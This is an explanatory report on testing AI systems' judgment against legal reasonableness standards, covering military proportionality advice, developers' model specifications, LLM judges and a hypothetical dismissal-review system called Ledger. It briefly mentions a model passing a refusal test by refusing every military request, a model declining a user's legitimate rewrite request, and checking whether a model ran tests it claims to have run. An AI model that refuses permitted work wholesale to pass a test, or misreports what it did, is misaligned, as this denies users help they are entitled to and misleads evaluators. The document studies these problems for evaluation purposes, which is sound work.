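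These requests are *clear cases*, and a model needs to handle them properly. But when a request openly asks for an excessive attack, the model doesn't have to work out whether the attack is excessive, which is the difficult part. A real commander would more likely ask for a plan to destroy a command post by midnight, and the model would have to notice the families upstairs and judge whether the harm to them was acceptable. A model could also pass a refusal test by refusing every military request, so the test should include lawful requests with similar wording.

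*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly in particular actions, and could be more aggressive. The game was designed to study escalation rather than proportionality. Escalation is a matter of strategy, and whether an action escalates a war doesn't determine whether it is lawful.

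### How to run the missing comparison

The 2020 study *Unreliable protection* checked whether experts and officers gave similar answers, responded to relevant facts and resisted biases. A tester could apply the same checks to an AI model.

Suppose the tester recruits 80 officers and 80 military lawyers and writes two new scenarios, so that no model has seen them in training. Each scenario asks for the largest number of expected civilian deaths that would not be excessive. Each has four versions, with neither, one or both of two changes. One change makes the target more valuable, which should raise the limit. The other adds that an unrelated strike in another country killed 60 civilians, which should make no difference. Each person reads one randomly chosen version of each scenario, so about 40 people answer each version. The model answers every version 50 times in separate conversations.

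The results for one scenario might look like this:

| Version | Median limit, officers and lawyers | Median limit, model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 15 |
| More valuable target | 20 | 30 |
| Unrelated strike mentioned | 11 | 24 |
| Both changes | 22 | 48 |

The model and people both double their limits in response to the target's value. But mentioning the unrelated strike raises the model's limit by 60% and people's by only 10%. This would be a serious fault in the model, even though nobody can prove that 10 or 15 is the correct limit.

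To see how unusual the model's limit of 15 is, the tester should look at individual answers as well as the median. If 30 of the 40 people who read the basic version gave a limit below 15, the model is more permissive than three-quarters of them. If their limits ranged from 0 to 100, as they might, its answer would not stand out. The tester should also report officers' and lawyers' answers separately, because the model might agree with the lawyers who advise on strikes but not with the officers who order them.

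Such a study would cost much less than In the Moment. Its main difficulty would be recruiting officers, which the 2020 researchers managed to do.

### Testing people and system together

Even a model that did well in this comparison might cause problems in a real headquarters. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, argued in *Testing the Limits* (August 2026) that AI companies mostly test their models in controlled, static conditions, which reveal little about how people use them under pressure. They want testers to examine the whole system: the model, its data and interface, the people who use it, the chain of command and the pace of work.

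Their main concern is systems that help officers find and rank targets. A person still approves each strike, but may have little time to check the system's advice or may trust it too much. Some Israeli soldiers reportedly had only 20 seconds to validate a target in Gaza. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, and AI helped choose and prioritise them.

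The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It works out at about 340 targets a day. If each took one officer 20 minutes to review, 15 officers working eight-hour shifts could review them all. To tell whether reviews are rushed, an investigator would need to know how many reviewers there are and how long they spend on each target. The report of 20 seconds is more worrying because it describes the time a reviewer had.

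In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch raises similar concerns and says an army cannot use time pressure as an excuse when it created that pressure by choosing a faster system. It also warns that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

US defence officials are more optimistic. Drinkall quotes Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy secretary of defense, as saying that AI can speed up commanders' decisions and "improve the quality and accuracy of those decisions". According to Shoker and Dorsey, the Defense Department has reported that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97% during an Army exercise. They object that nobody has independently verified this and that faster work is not necessarily more accurate. A tester could settle part of the dispute by giving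 the assistant and a human team the same map, with known schools and hospitals, and counting how many each missed.

Existing rules require some testing but do not explain how to test advice about proportionality. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would violate international law. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapon systems and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Software that recommends targets for a person to approve does not clearly count as an autonomous weapon system.

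A tester could divide officers at random into two groups, one that judges strikes alone and one that first sees a model's recommendation. Some of the recommendations should be deliberately wrong. Suppose 3% of officers working alone approve a clearly excessive strike, but 25% approve it when the model recommends it. The model has then led 22% of officers into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. A test of the model alone would show how often it gives bad advice, but not how often people follow it.

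The same method works on borderline cases, where there is no correct answer. Suppose half the officers approve a strike when they work alone, 70% approve after the model recommends it, and 30% approve after the model recommends against it. The recommendation then changes the approval rate by 40 percentage points. That may be acceptable if the model points out facts the officers had missed, so the tester should compare recommendations that give reasons with ones that give only a verdict.

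To measure the effect of workload, the tester can give some officers five files an hour and others 60. If the model's recommendation changes the approval rate by 40 percentage points at the slower pace and 65 at the faster one, the officers with 60 files are relying more on the model because they have less time to think.

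## Testing models against their developers' written principles

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document about how their models should behave. Both documents leave much to the model's judgment, as legislators do when they require "reasonable care". This makes it hard to test whether a model complies, because competent readers can disagree about what the text requires.

### Two documents that call for judgment

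OpenAI reorganised its written principles, the Model Spec, around five values on 29 October 2026. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, support people's agency and act with care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can "exercise good judgment" in situations their instructions don't cover.

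OpenAI's update to its Model Spec removed much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It also added a subsection, "consider context carefully", on how a model should use past conversations and other evidence to judge what someone wants. Acting with care now includes following relevant social and professional norms. Nobody could list those norms for every profession, so the model has to work out which ones apply.

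Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the absolute prohibitions and the basic order of authority among OpenAI, the developers who build on its models, and users did not change. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and give no help with difficult cases. A tester who used only such *clear cases* would learn little about a model's judgment.

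Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is 84 pages long and discusses the reasons behind the values the company wants Claude to follow (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). The previous constitution was a list of separate principles. In the new one, Anthropic generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment" over strict rules. By good values it means "genuine care and ethical motivation" together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than a fixed set of correct values.

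Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals. OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models do not fully reflect the updated Spec, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). When a model fails a test, the cause may therefore be its training or unclear wording in the document.

### Forcing principles into conflict

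In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in the text of developers' principles. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three AI models then wrote requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The models also wrote versions in which the user leans towards one of the values. The process produced more than 410,000 requests, from which the researchers selected a varied set of about 300,000.

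Researchers compared how 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to requests that each involved two values. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), which the researchers used to score the models' responses. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores on whichever value divided the models more. If six models score 1 and six score 5, the standard deviation is 2, above the cutoff of 1.5 for high disagreement. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

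The researchers then tested whether five OpenAI models complied with the April 2025 version of the Model Spec. Three *LLM judges* (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the whole Spec along with each request and response. A response failed if at least two judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| | Random requests | Requests that divided OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
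| All five models pass | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some pass and some fail | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| All five models fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues take the bottom row as a sign of trouble in the Spec, because if five models respond in different ways and none complies, perhaps no response could. For example, they found that the principle "assume best intentions" conflicts with the safety restrictions when a request might come from a researcher or from someone dangerous. The inference is sensible but not conclusive, since the models might share a weakness or the judges might be too strict. The result also depends heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined. Among the requests that divided the models most, all five failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough to fail a response.

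### How far the judges agreed

Claude flagged 48.1% of 5,000 responses as problematic, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of responses. The researchers report a kappa of 0.42, using *Fleiss' kappa*, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. That fits the other figures, since pairs of judges agreed about 72% of the time on average and would have agreed about 52% by chance.

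The same figures imply that all three judges agreed on about 58% of the responses and split two to one on the other 42%. For those responses, the result would have changed if one judge in the majority had read the Spec differently.

Differences in strictness explain only part of the disagreement. Claude and o3 disagreed on 32% of responses. If Claude had only been stricter, it would have flagged everything o3 did plus another 13% of responses, and they would have disagreed only on that 13%. In one case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini rated the refusal as compliant because the Spec let a model push back politely against a request that runs counter to the user's interests. Claude rated it as non-compliant because the Spec allowed users to have their own material transformed.

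Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the Spec rather than mistakes. But no human panel judged the same responses, so we can't tell whether agreement of 0.42 is low for this text. If people who know the Spec well also reached about 0.42, the likely problem would be the Spec's wording. Human agreement of 0.8 would suggest that the LLM judges were at fault, as one was when it passed legal drafts that misapplied the law.

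The study also treats some variation that the Spec permits as a defect. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build self-defence tools, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe, but the judges passed them all. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Spec lacks the detail to separate better responses from worse ones. That is a fault if OpenAI wants the best response, but not if the Spec is only meant to define a permissible range.

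### Measuring disagreement among reasonable readers

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem with interpreting statutes. Courts have appeals, precedents and *canons of construction*, which are conventional guides to reading a law. The paper argues that AI training has no comparable safeguards, so vague principles are riskier there than in law.

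Their measure uses a set of "reasonable interpreters". An interpreter is reasonable if their reading relies on the rule's text, has some legal or practical support, and does not contradict itself. Each one decides whether a response complies, and the researchers calculate the entropy of the answers. For a yes-or-no question, where p is the share who answer yes:

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

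The entropy of the interpreters' verdicts is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly. Suppose the rule is to respect everyone's privacy, and a model writes a wedding toast that mentions the groom's divorce. If nine of 12 interpreters accept the toast because the guests already know about the divorce, and three object, the entropy is 0.81. If the rule instead forbids revealing anything a person has kept secret, 11 might accept the toast, and the entropy would fall to 0.41.

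Entropy measures how divided the interpreters are but not which side is larger. It would also be 0.81 if nine objected and three accepted. If a new wording led all 12 to approve a harmful response, the entropy would be 0, the best possible score.

He et al. adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and had five open models apply them to real chatbot conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%. Part of the reason may be that the rule is hard to apply to most conversations, such as a request for a pancake recipe, because they have little to do with it.

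For the five rules that divided the models most, the paper also tests a remedy that leaves the text unchanged. It tells all five models to read the rule in the same way, such as narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. Disagreement on all five rules was at or near its highest without such an instruction, though some instructions helped much less than others. Restricting the ways of reading a rule can increase entropy, although the paper argues that it cannot. If 12 interpreters split 11 to 1 and the restriction leaves only the dissenter and one member of the majority, entropy rises from 0.41 to 1.

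The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. A model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for ones that reduced disagreement without changing the meaning much. Three of the five results were:

| Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, family and property rights | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
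| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who reviewed the changes saw no substantial shift in meaning. A lawyer probably would see one, at least in the first row, where a duty to oppose torture has become a duty not to promote it. A neutral history of the Inquisition clearly doesn't promote torture, but it may not oppose it either. Some of the new agreement may therefore come from asking less of the model. The 12 interpreters in this experiment were also a single model with 12 different instructions, so people might still disagree about the new wording. He et al. acknowledge that a more consistent reading may not be what the rule's author intended.

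### A reasonable person standard for AI

Developers could also adopt the law's *reasonable person* standard. *Position: The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) argues that AI researchers should make it an explicit goal. Models increasingly do things that people do, and the law already uses this standard to judge people in situations that rule-makers did not foresee. The standard also draws attention to the kind of mistake a model makes, whereas most benchmarks only count mistakes.

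Another attraction is that courts often don't need to know what someone secretly intended, and a model's intent is hard even to define. In a Missouri case of 1907, an employee threatened to quit unless the company renewed his contract. Its president replied, "go ahead, you're all right", and later denied meaning to renew it. The court held the company to the contract because a reasonable listener would have taken his reply as a promise. Rane sees the same principle in a recent Canadian ruling that made an airline liable for false information from its chatbot.

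The proposal leaves open whose idea of reasonableness counts. Rane describes an AI system that searches drone footage of African national parks for poachers. A system developed in an American laboratory may not distinguish a poacher from a farmer shooting a predator to protect livestock. Rane recommends involving local communities early, but they may disagree among themselves, as Americans did about the police chase. The developer must also choose between the perspectives of ordinary people and professionals. In one of Rane's cases, the U.S. Supreme Court judged police use of force from the perspective of a reasonable officer.

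Reasonableness is also difficult to measure. Rane stresses that the reasonable person is not the average person, who may sometimes text while driving. A tester should therefore ask a panel which responses a reasonable person could give, rather than survey what people do. Rane doubts that anyone can neatly quantify reasonableness in advance, and cites a Nevada trial judge who told jurors that "beyond a reasonable doubt" was about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The state's supreme court reversed the decision.

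That ruling does not prevent a tester from counting how many panel members accept a response, because the judge's error was to give jurors a number in place of the standard. But a developer who trains a model to maximise the count similarly replaces the standard with a number. The model would learn to give whatever response most of the panel accepts, even when a minority has good grounds to object.

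### Tighter wording or more room for judgment

More precise principles would make compliance easier to test, and Zhang and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, more examples and explicit treatment of unusual cases. OpenAI's 2026 update added guidance on context and oversight but removed much of the detail on style. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI argues that a model that only follows instructions literally will fail in cases users did not fully anticipate, where its abilities matter most. It also warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants.

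Anthropic accepts that relying on judgment means somewhat less "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". It prefers clear rules where errors would be severe, where a model's judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. In other cases, it wants models to understand the reasons for a principle so they can apply it in new situations.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to send an angry email and might regret it later. Under the Spec, the model can raise this "when appropriate", but should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. OpenAI could instead require confirmation before a model sends any email containing an insult. A tester could check that rule by counting insulting emails sent without confirmation, but the rule would interrupt friends who insult each other for fun and miss a polite resignation letter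 written in a rage.

Under the Spec's wording, a tester needs a panel to judge when a warning is appropriate, but some checks don't need an agreed verdict. For example, if the user mentioned last week that they always regret emails sent after midnight, a warning should become more likely. Other parts of the Spec can be tested against *ground truth*. A tester can check whether a model ran the software tests it claims to have run, and can often ask the person who wrote an unclear request what they meant.

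The tester can also ask the people who wrote the principles what they intended, and they can amend the principles if the answer is unexpected. A panel of the people who wrote Anthropic's principles would be well placed to judge whether Claude behaves as the company intended. The tester would need a panel from outside the company to judge whether those intentions were reasonable.

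## Setting the pass mark and deciding what a pass permits

A tester who has run all these tests still has to decide whether anyone may use the system. Averaging the results is unsafe because high scores on some tests can hide failures on another. A system that scores 90% on clear cases and 100% on three other tests averages 97.5%, yet it gets one clear case in ten wrong.

It is safer to set a series of gates and stop at the first failure:

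1. The system makes no errors on clear cases.
2. Its answers never move the wrong way when a relevant fact changes.
3. Its answers stay the same when only the wording, names or order change.
4. It agrees with the panel about as well as the members agree with one another, on types of case where they agree enough to make the comparison meaningful.
5. It passes the same comparison within each group on the panel.

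The early gates catch faults that hardly any panel member would defend. They also cost less, because checking relevant facts and rewording takes many runs of the model but few human judgments. Arbel found that getting the direction of an effect right is the easier task for models, so there is little point in testing a system further if it fails there. The tester should write down every pass mark before seeing any results.

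### A system that fails one gate

Suppose a British supermarket chain wants an AI system called Ledger to review proposed dismissals for misconduct. Ledger reads each file and assesses whether a reasonable employer could dismiss the worker. A panel of 20 employment judges, 20 personnel managers and 20 union officials answers the same question.

| Gate | Pass mark | Ledger's result |
|---|---|---|
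| Clear cases | No errors in 300 cases | Pass: no errors |
| Relevant facts | No wrong-way change of 5 percentage points or more in any of 40 pairs | Pass: right direction in 26 pairs, no difference in 14 |
| Stability | Rewording changes the answer at most 3 points more often than rerunning the same file | Pass: 5% against 4% |
| Whole panel | Replacing one of three people with Ledger raises disagreement by less than a tenth | Pass: agreement rises from 0.30 to 0.34 |
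| Each group | The same within all three groups | Fail: union officials |

The clear cases include a worker who stole £5,000 and one who was five minutes late once. Ten panel members read each case, and the tester keeps it only if all ten agree and a lawyer confirms their answer is legally sound. A system that erred on 1% of such cases would have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If Ledger gets all 300 right, the chain can therefore be fairly confident that its error rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. If Ledger reads 2,000 clear cases a year, it could still get up to 20 wrong.

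For the relevant facts, each pair of files differs in one detail, such as whether the worker had already received a final warning. A test with few runs rarely produces a statistically significant result, so Ledger should not pass just because no reversal was significant. The tester runs each version 1,000 times, which is enough to rule out a reversal of 5 points.

Before comparing Ledger with the panel, the tester checks how well the panel's members agree with each other. On 300 borderline cases of theft, fighting and absence, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) is 0.30, above the minimum of about 0.2 recommended for AltRA-Test. On 100 cases about workers' social media posts, agreement is only 0.08, so the tester makes no comparison and reports those cases as untested.

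The results by group are:

| Group | Agreement among members | Agreement with Ledger replacing one | Lowest agreement allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment judges | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Personnel managers | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Union officials | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Ledger's answer matches a typical judge's on 74% of these cases, but a typical union official's on only 59%. Most of the disagreements with officials are cases where Ledger accepts the dismissal of a long-serving worker with no earlier warnings. The result for the whole panel hid this because two-thirds of the panel are judges and managers.

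This failure does not prove that Ledger is wrong about the law, since a tribunal might side with the judges. But the tester decided beforehand that all three groups had to pass, and dropping the union officials now would defeat the purpose of including them. The chain could honestly write:

> Ledger made no errors on 300 clear cases. Its answers moved in the right direction when relevant facts changed, and rewording rarely changed them. On borderline cases of theft, fighting and absence, it agreed with employment judges and personnel managers about as well as they agreed with one another. It did not reach that standard with union officials, who often rejected dismissals of long-serving workers that Ledger accepted. We have no comparison with people for cases about social media. We tested Ledger on written files and did not test whether it can investigate what happened.

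The chain could not write that Ledger is "as fair as a judge" or give a single figure for its accuracy.

A series of gates will also stop some good systems. If a good system has a 95% chance of passing each of five gates, and the results are independent, it will pass all five only 77% of the time. The owner can reasonably try again, but should use new cases and report every attempt. Otherwise a weak system may eventually pass by luck, or because its developers have adjusted it to the test. A new version of the model also needs a new test.

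### One answer for every borderline case

Suppose 60% of reasonable employers would dismiss a worker on certain facts. Among 100 such workers at different companies, about 60 would lose their jobs. If every company follows Ledger and Ledger accepts the dismissal, all 100 lose their jobs. Each dismissal may be within the permissible range, but together they turn a standard that allowed either answer into a rule requiring dismissal, which Parliament didn't write and no court has heard arguments about.

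The concern is realistic, because models have given nearly identical answers to questions that people answer in widely different ways. A shared system also spreads its mistakes. If Ledger undervalued long service, it would harm workers wherever companies used it, while a manager with the same fault harms only the workers in one store. Courts might also learn less about a standard if decision-makers stopped trying different answers.

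But variation between judges is often unfair. A Colombian applicant who lost before the strict immigration judge in Miami would probably have been granted asylum by the lenient one in the same building. Arbel describes a related fear among critics of open standards, that judges use them to pass off their own biases as common sense.

This reply is convincing when decisions vary with who hears the case or what mood they are in. It is weaker when people disagree for reasons they can state and others can challenge, as the union officials do about long service. Making Ledger choose at random in proportion to human opinion would not help, because outcomes would again depend on chance, but without the reasons people give. It would be better for Ledger to report how opinion divides on a borderline case and leave the choice to a person who has to explain it.

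### Can a number stand in for a commander's judgment?

A more basic objection is that scoring misrepresents these judgments. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) warns that AI tools may reduce assessments of proportionality in war to computation and sideline the ethical and legal reasoning they require. She accepts that such tools can improve commanders' awareness of a situation and sometimes help protect civilians, but sees them as the latest step in a longer trend towards using numbers to run wars, which includes the casualty limits for approving strikes.

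Dorsey also rejects the common argument that errors in these tools matter little because a person makes the final decision. Software that selects the targets and estimates the harm has already shaped the commander's decision. A similar objection applies to the gates, because a commander who knows that a system has passed may check its advice less carefully.

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who doesn't exist. Real soldiers may be exhausted, terrified or grieving for a friend, and Heller sees no reason to believe they are any better at the judgments proportionality requires. He concedes that machines will struggle to assess military advantage, and that nobody can always put harm and advantage on one scale. Much of his case for autonomous weapons is that more accurate weapons harm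 fewer bystanders, so fewer attacks raise difficult questions of proportionality. That would be a real benefit, but it wouldn't show that a machine can make the difficult judgments that remain.

In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller argue that whether machines or soldiers comply better with the law of war is an empirical question. They propose listing the mental tasks that each legal principle requires, then comparing how well people and machines perform them now and might perform them later. In one example, a soldier must recognise that women cutting grass are holding sickles, not rifles. They report that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties during the war in Afghanistan.

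Their examples have right answers, since the object is either a sickle or a rifle. They are therefore strong evidence that people misidentify targets, but weak evidence about how well people weigh lives against military gain. The officers' disagreement in *Unreliable protection* is better evidence about weighing. The first three gates aren't specific to machines, so a tester could put officers through them too. An officer who approves a strike expected to kill 25 civilians, but rejects the same strike with 5 expected deaths, has made a mistake that everyone can recognise but that might go unnoticed without a test.

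Bo (2025) argues in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that comparing humans with autonomous weapon systems (AWS) is misleading, because many states plan to have people and machines work together, and their errors will be hard to separate. If Bo is right, a system that passes a test on its own may still be unsafe to use.

### Does the law care who decides?

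If the law only limits what happens to civilians, a system that causes no excessive harm complies with it, however it reaches its decisions. Jensen (2020), in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, examined what states have said about the legal role of human decisions, many of them in talks on a conventional weapons treaty. He found no consensus, and concluded that the law does not currently require a human to select and engage targets. The lack of consensus is good evidence that states have not agreed on a new requirement. It is weaker evidence on whether the existing duty to weigh harm against advantage already assumes a human judge.

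*The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (Benvenisti and Lieblich, 2016) argues that leaving such decisions to autonomous weapons is unlawful. It treats modern warfare as a use of executive power against individuals, which should carry a duty to exercise proper discretion, as it does in administrative law. On that view, an acceptable result does not excuse a defective process, which is also how the U.S. Supreme Court approached sentencing in *Gall*.

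*Programmed to Obey* (2025) objects to autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules better than people do. The law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not require them, and people can choose to do better than the law requires. Suppose officers consider 80 of 100 proposed strikes lawful but would order only 50. A system that recommends all 80 makes no legal error but would still produce 30 more strikes than the officers would order. A tester can detect this difference by asking officers both which strikes are lawful and which they would order.

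A compromise is to use AI for forecasts and leave the weighing to people. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, considers a different kind of proportionality, which limits how much force a state may use in self-defence. He doubts it would be easy to translate into code, but accepts that predictions can contribute to a leader's good-faith assessment. Forecasts are also easier to test, because investigators can sometimes compare expected deaths with actual deaths.

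### Who answers for the decision

A legal standard also determines who is responsible. An employer must act reasonably when dismissing someone, and those who plan an attack must weigh the harm it would cause. An agreement score of 0.34 can't take on that responsibility, because it can't be cross-examined or punished. A manager who tells a tribunal only that Ledger approved the dismissal has not explained why the company thought it reasonable.

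Bo explains that war crimes convictions generally require intent or knowledge, so if an AI system makes an error that nobody intended or foresaw, there may be no one to convict. Heller answers that the same is true when a soldier kills civilians by mistake, and that autonomous weapons are a problem only if they widen this gap in accountability. He also argues that the decision to kill is really made by the people who determine what kinds of targets a machine will attack, not by the machine. Bo agrees that the gap already exists but does not accept it as inevitable. She wants accountability to cover the whole system, including its programmers and users.

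Given this dispute, a system's owner should name the person who will answer for its decisions before it goes into use, and give that person the authority to overrule it or switch it off. At the supermarket chain, this could be the director who approved Ledger, as well as the manager who signs each dismissal. If nobody will accept that role, a good test result does not justify using the system.

### What ordinary people think and what the law demands

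The value of agreeing with people depends on what the law asks. Arbel divides reasonableness standards into three kinds:

| Type of standard | Example | Best use of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: what people think or understand | Would this advertisement mislead a reasonable consumer? | Estimating people's answers, where its value is most direct |
| Hybrid: partly what people think, partly what they should do | Was this driver negligent? | Informing a person who makes the value judgment |
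| Normative: what the law demands, whatever people think | Was this precaution worth its cost under Learned Hand's formula? | Showing where a ruling departs from ordinary opinion |

A descriptive question comes closest to having an answer key, because a good survey can answer it. When the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed its policy on "Made in USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a survey about 25 years old. Arbel suggests that regulators could use simulated consumers for a quick check before deciding whether to pay for a new survey. They could show some simulated consumers only the front of a juice carton that advertises natural fruit, and others the full list of ingredients. If the first group is much more likely to believe that the juice has no artificial flavours, the label may be misleading.

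Arbel considers models least suitable as decision-makers when the standard is normative, but still useful for making courts more candid. If a judge rules that no reasonable person would feel coerced by a police search, but simulated people do, the judge should admit that the ruling is a choice about values, not a description of public opinion. Arbel would also have courts tell the parties which model they consulted and how they worded the question, so that the parties can challenge both.

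The pass marks should follow the same division. For a misleading label, the main test should be whether the system agrees with a representative sample of consumers. For a normative standard, the gates on clear cases and relevant facts deserve more weight, as do the system's reasons. Proportionality in war seems closer to a normative standard, since a survey showing that most people would accept 100 civilian deaths would not make those deaths lawful.

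### When the panel has learned from the system

Panel comparison becomes less informative once people use the system at work. Suppose 60% of managers agree with Ledger on a borderline case before the chain introduces it. Two years later, half of the managers who disagreed consult it regularly, and half of those have adopted its answer. Agreement has risen from 60% to 70% (0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.10), although Ledger has not changed.

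The new figure looks like an improvement, but the managers are partly repeating what they learned from Ledger. A rival system that reflects their earlier views could now do worse. If developers also train the next version on the managers' recent decisions, each version will seem to confirm the one before. Dorsey warns that people may lose some of their capacity for judgment, which would make the problem worse because the tester needs people who can still recognise a bad answer.

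Keeping the original panel's answers gives the tester a fixed point of comparison. But opinions can also change for good reasons, such as a new court ruling, so the company should not be bound by old answers forever. To find out whether Ledger is changing managers' opinions, the chain could give it to a random half of its stores for the first year. If managers in both halves change their views equally, Ledger is probably not the cause. If only the managers who use Ledger move towards its answers, the tester should recruit the next panel from people who have not used it.

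### What a pass can support

Ledger is least risky to use as a second opinion. The manager records a decision and reasons first, then sees Ledger's answer and explains any difference. If the answer is that no reasonable employer could dismiss the worker, the manager should stop and reconsider. The manager should not treat the opposite answer as clearance, because Ledger failed among union officials by accepting too many dismissals by their standards.

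Ledger could also flag managers whose judgments are unusual. If it disagrees with most managers on about 10% of files and with one manager on 40%, head office has a good reason to read that manager's files. The flag should prompt a review but not decide its outcome, because the unusual manager may be right. Ledger must be stable for this use, since a system that reacts to wording might flag people for how they write.

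Advice given before a decision has more influence, so testing must also cover how people decide when they use the system. On a borderline case, Ledger should give the facts on each side and show how the panel's groups tend to divide, because a recommendation alone would hide the disagreement found in testing.

A pass could support, at most, letting a system make decisions that people can appeal. Ledger failed a gate, so it does not qualify for that use. Even a system that passed every gate would need a named person responsible for it, and appeals would have to go to someone who reads the file before seeing the system's answer. The owner should also check decisions that nobody appeals. Suppose a system makes 4,000 decisions a year, 400 people appeal and 100 win. If reviewers read 200 of the other 3,600 files and find 10 indefensible decisions, about 180 of the 3,600 are probably indefensible.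 An appeal can give a worker the job back but cannot undo an air strike, so a system that passes every gate on targeting cases should still only advise.
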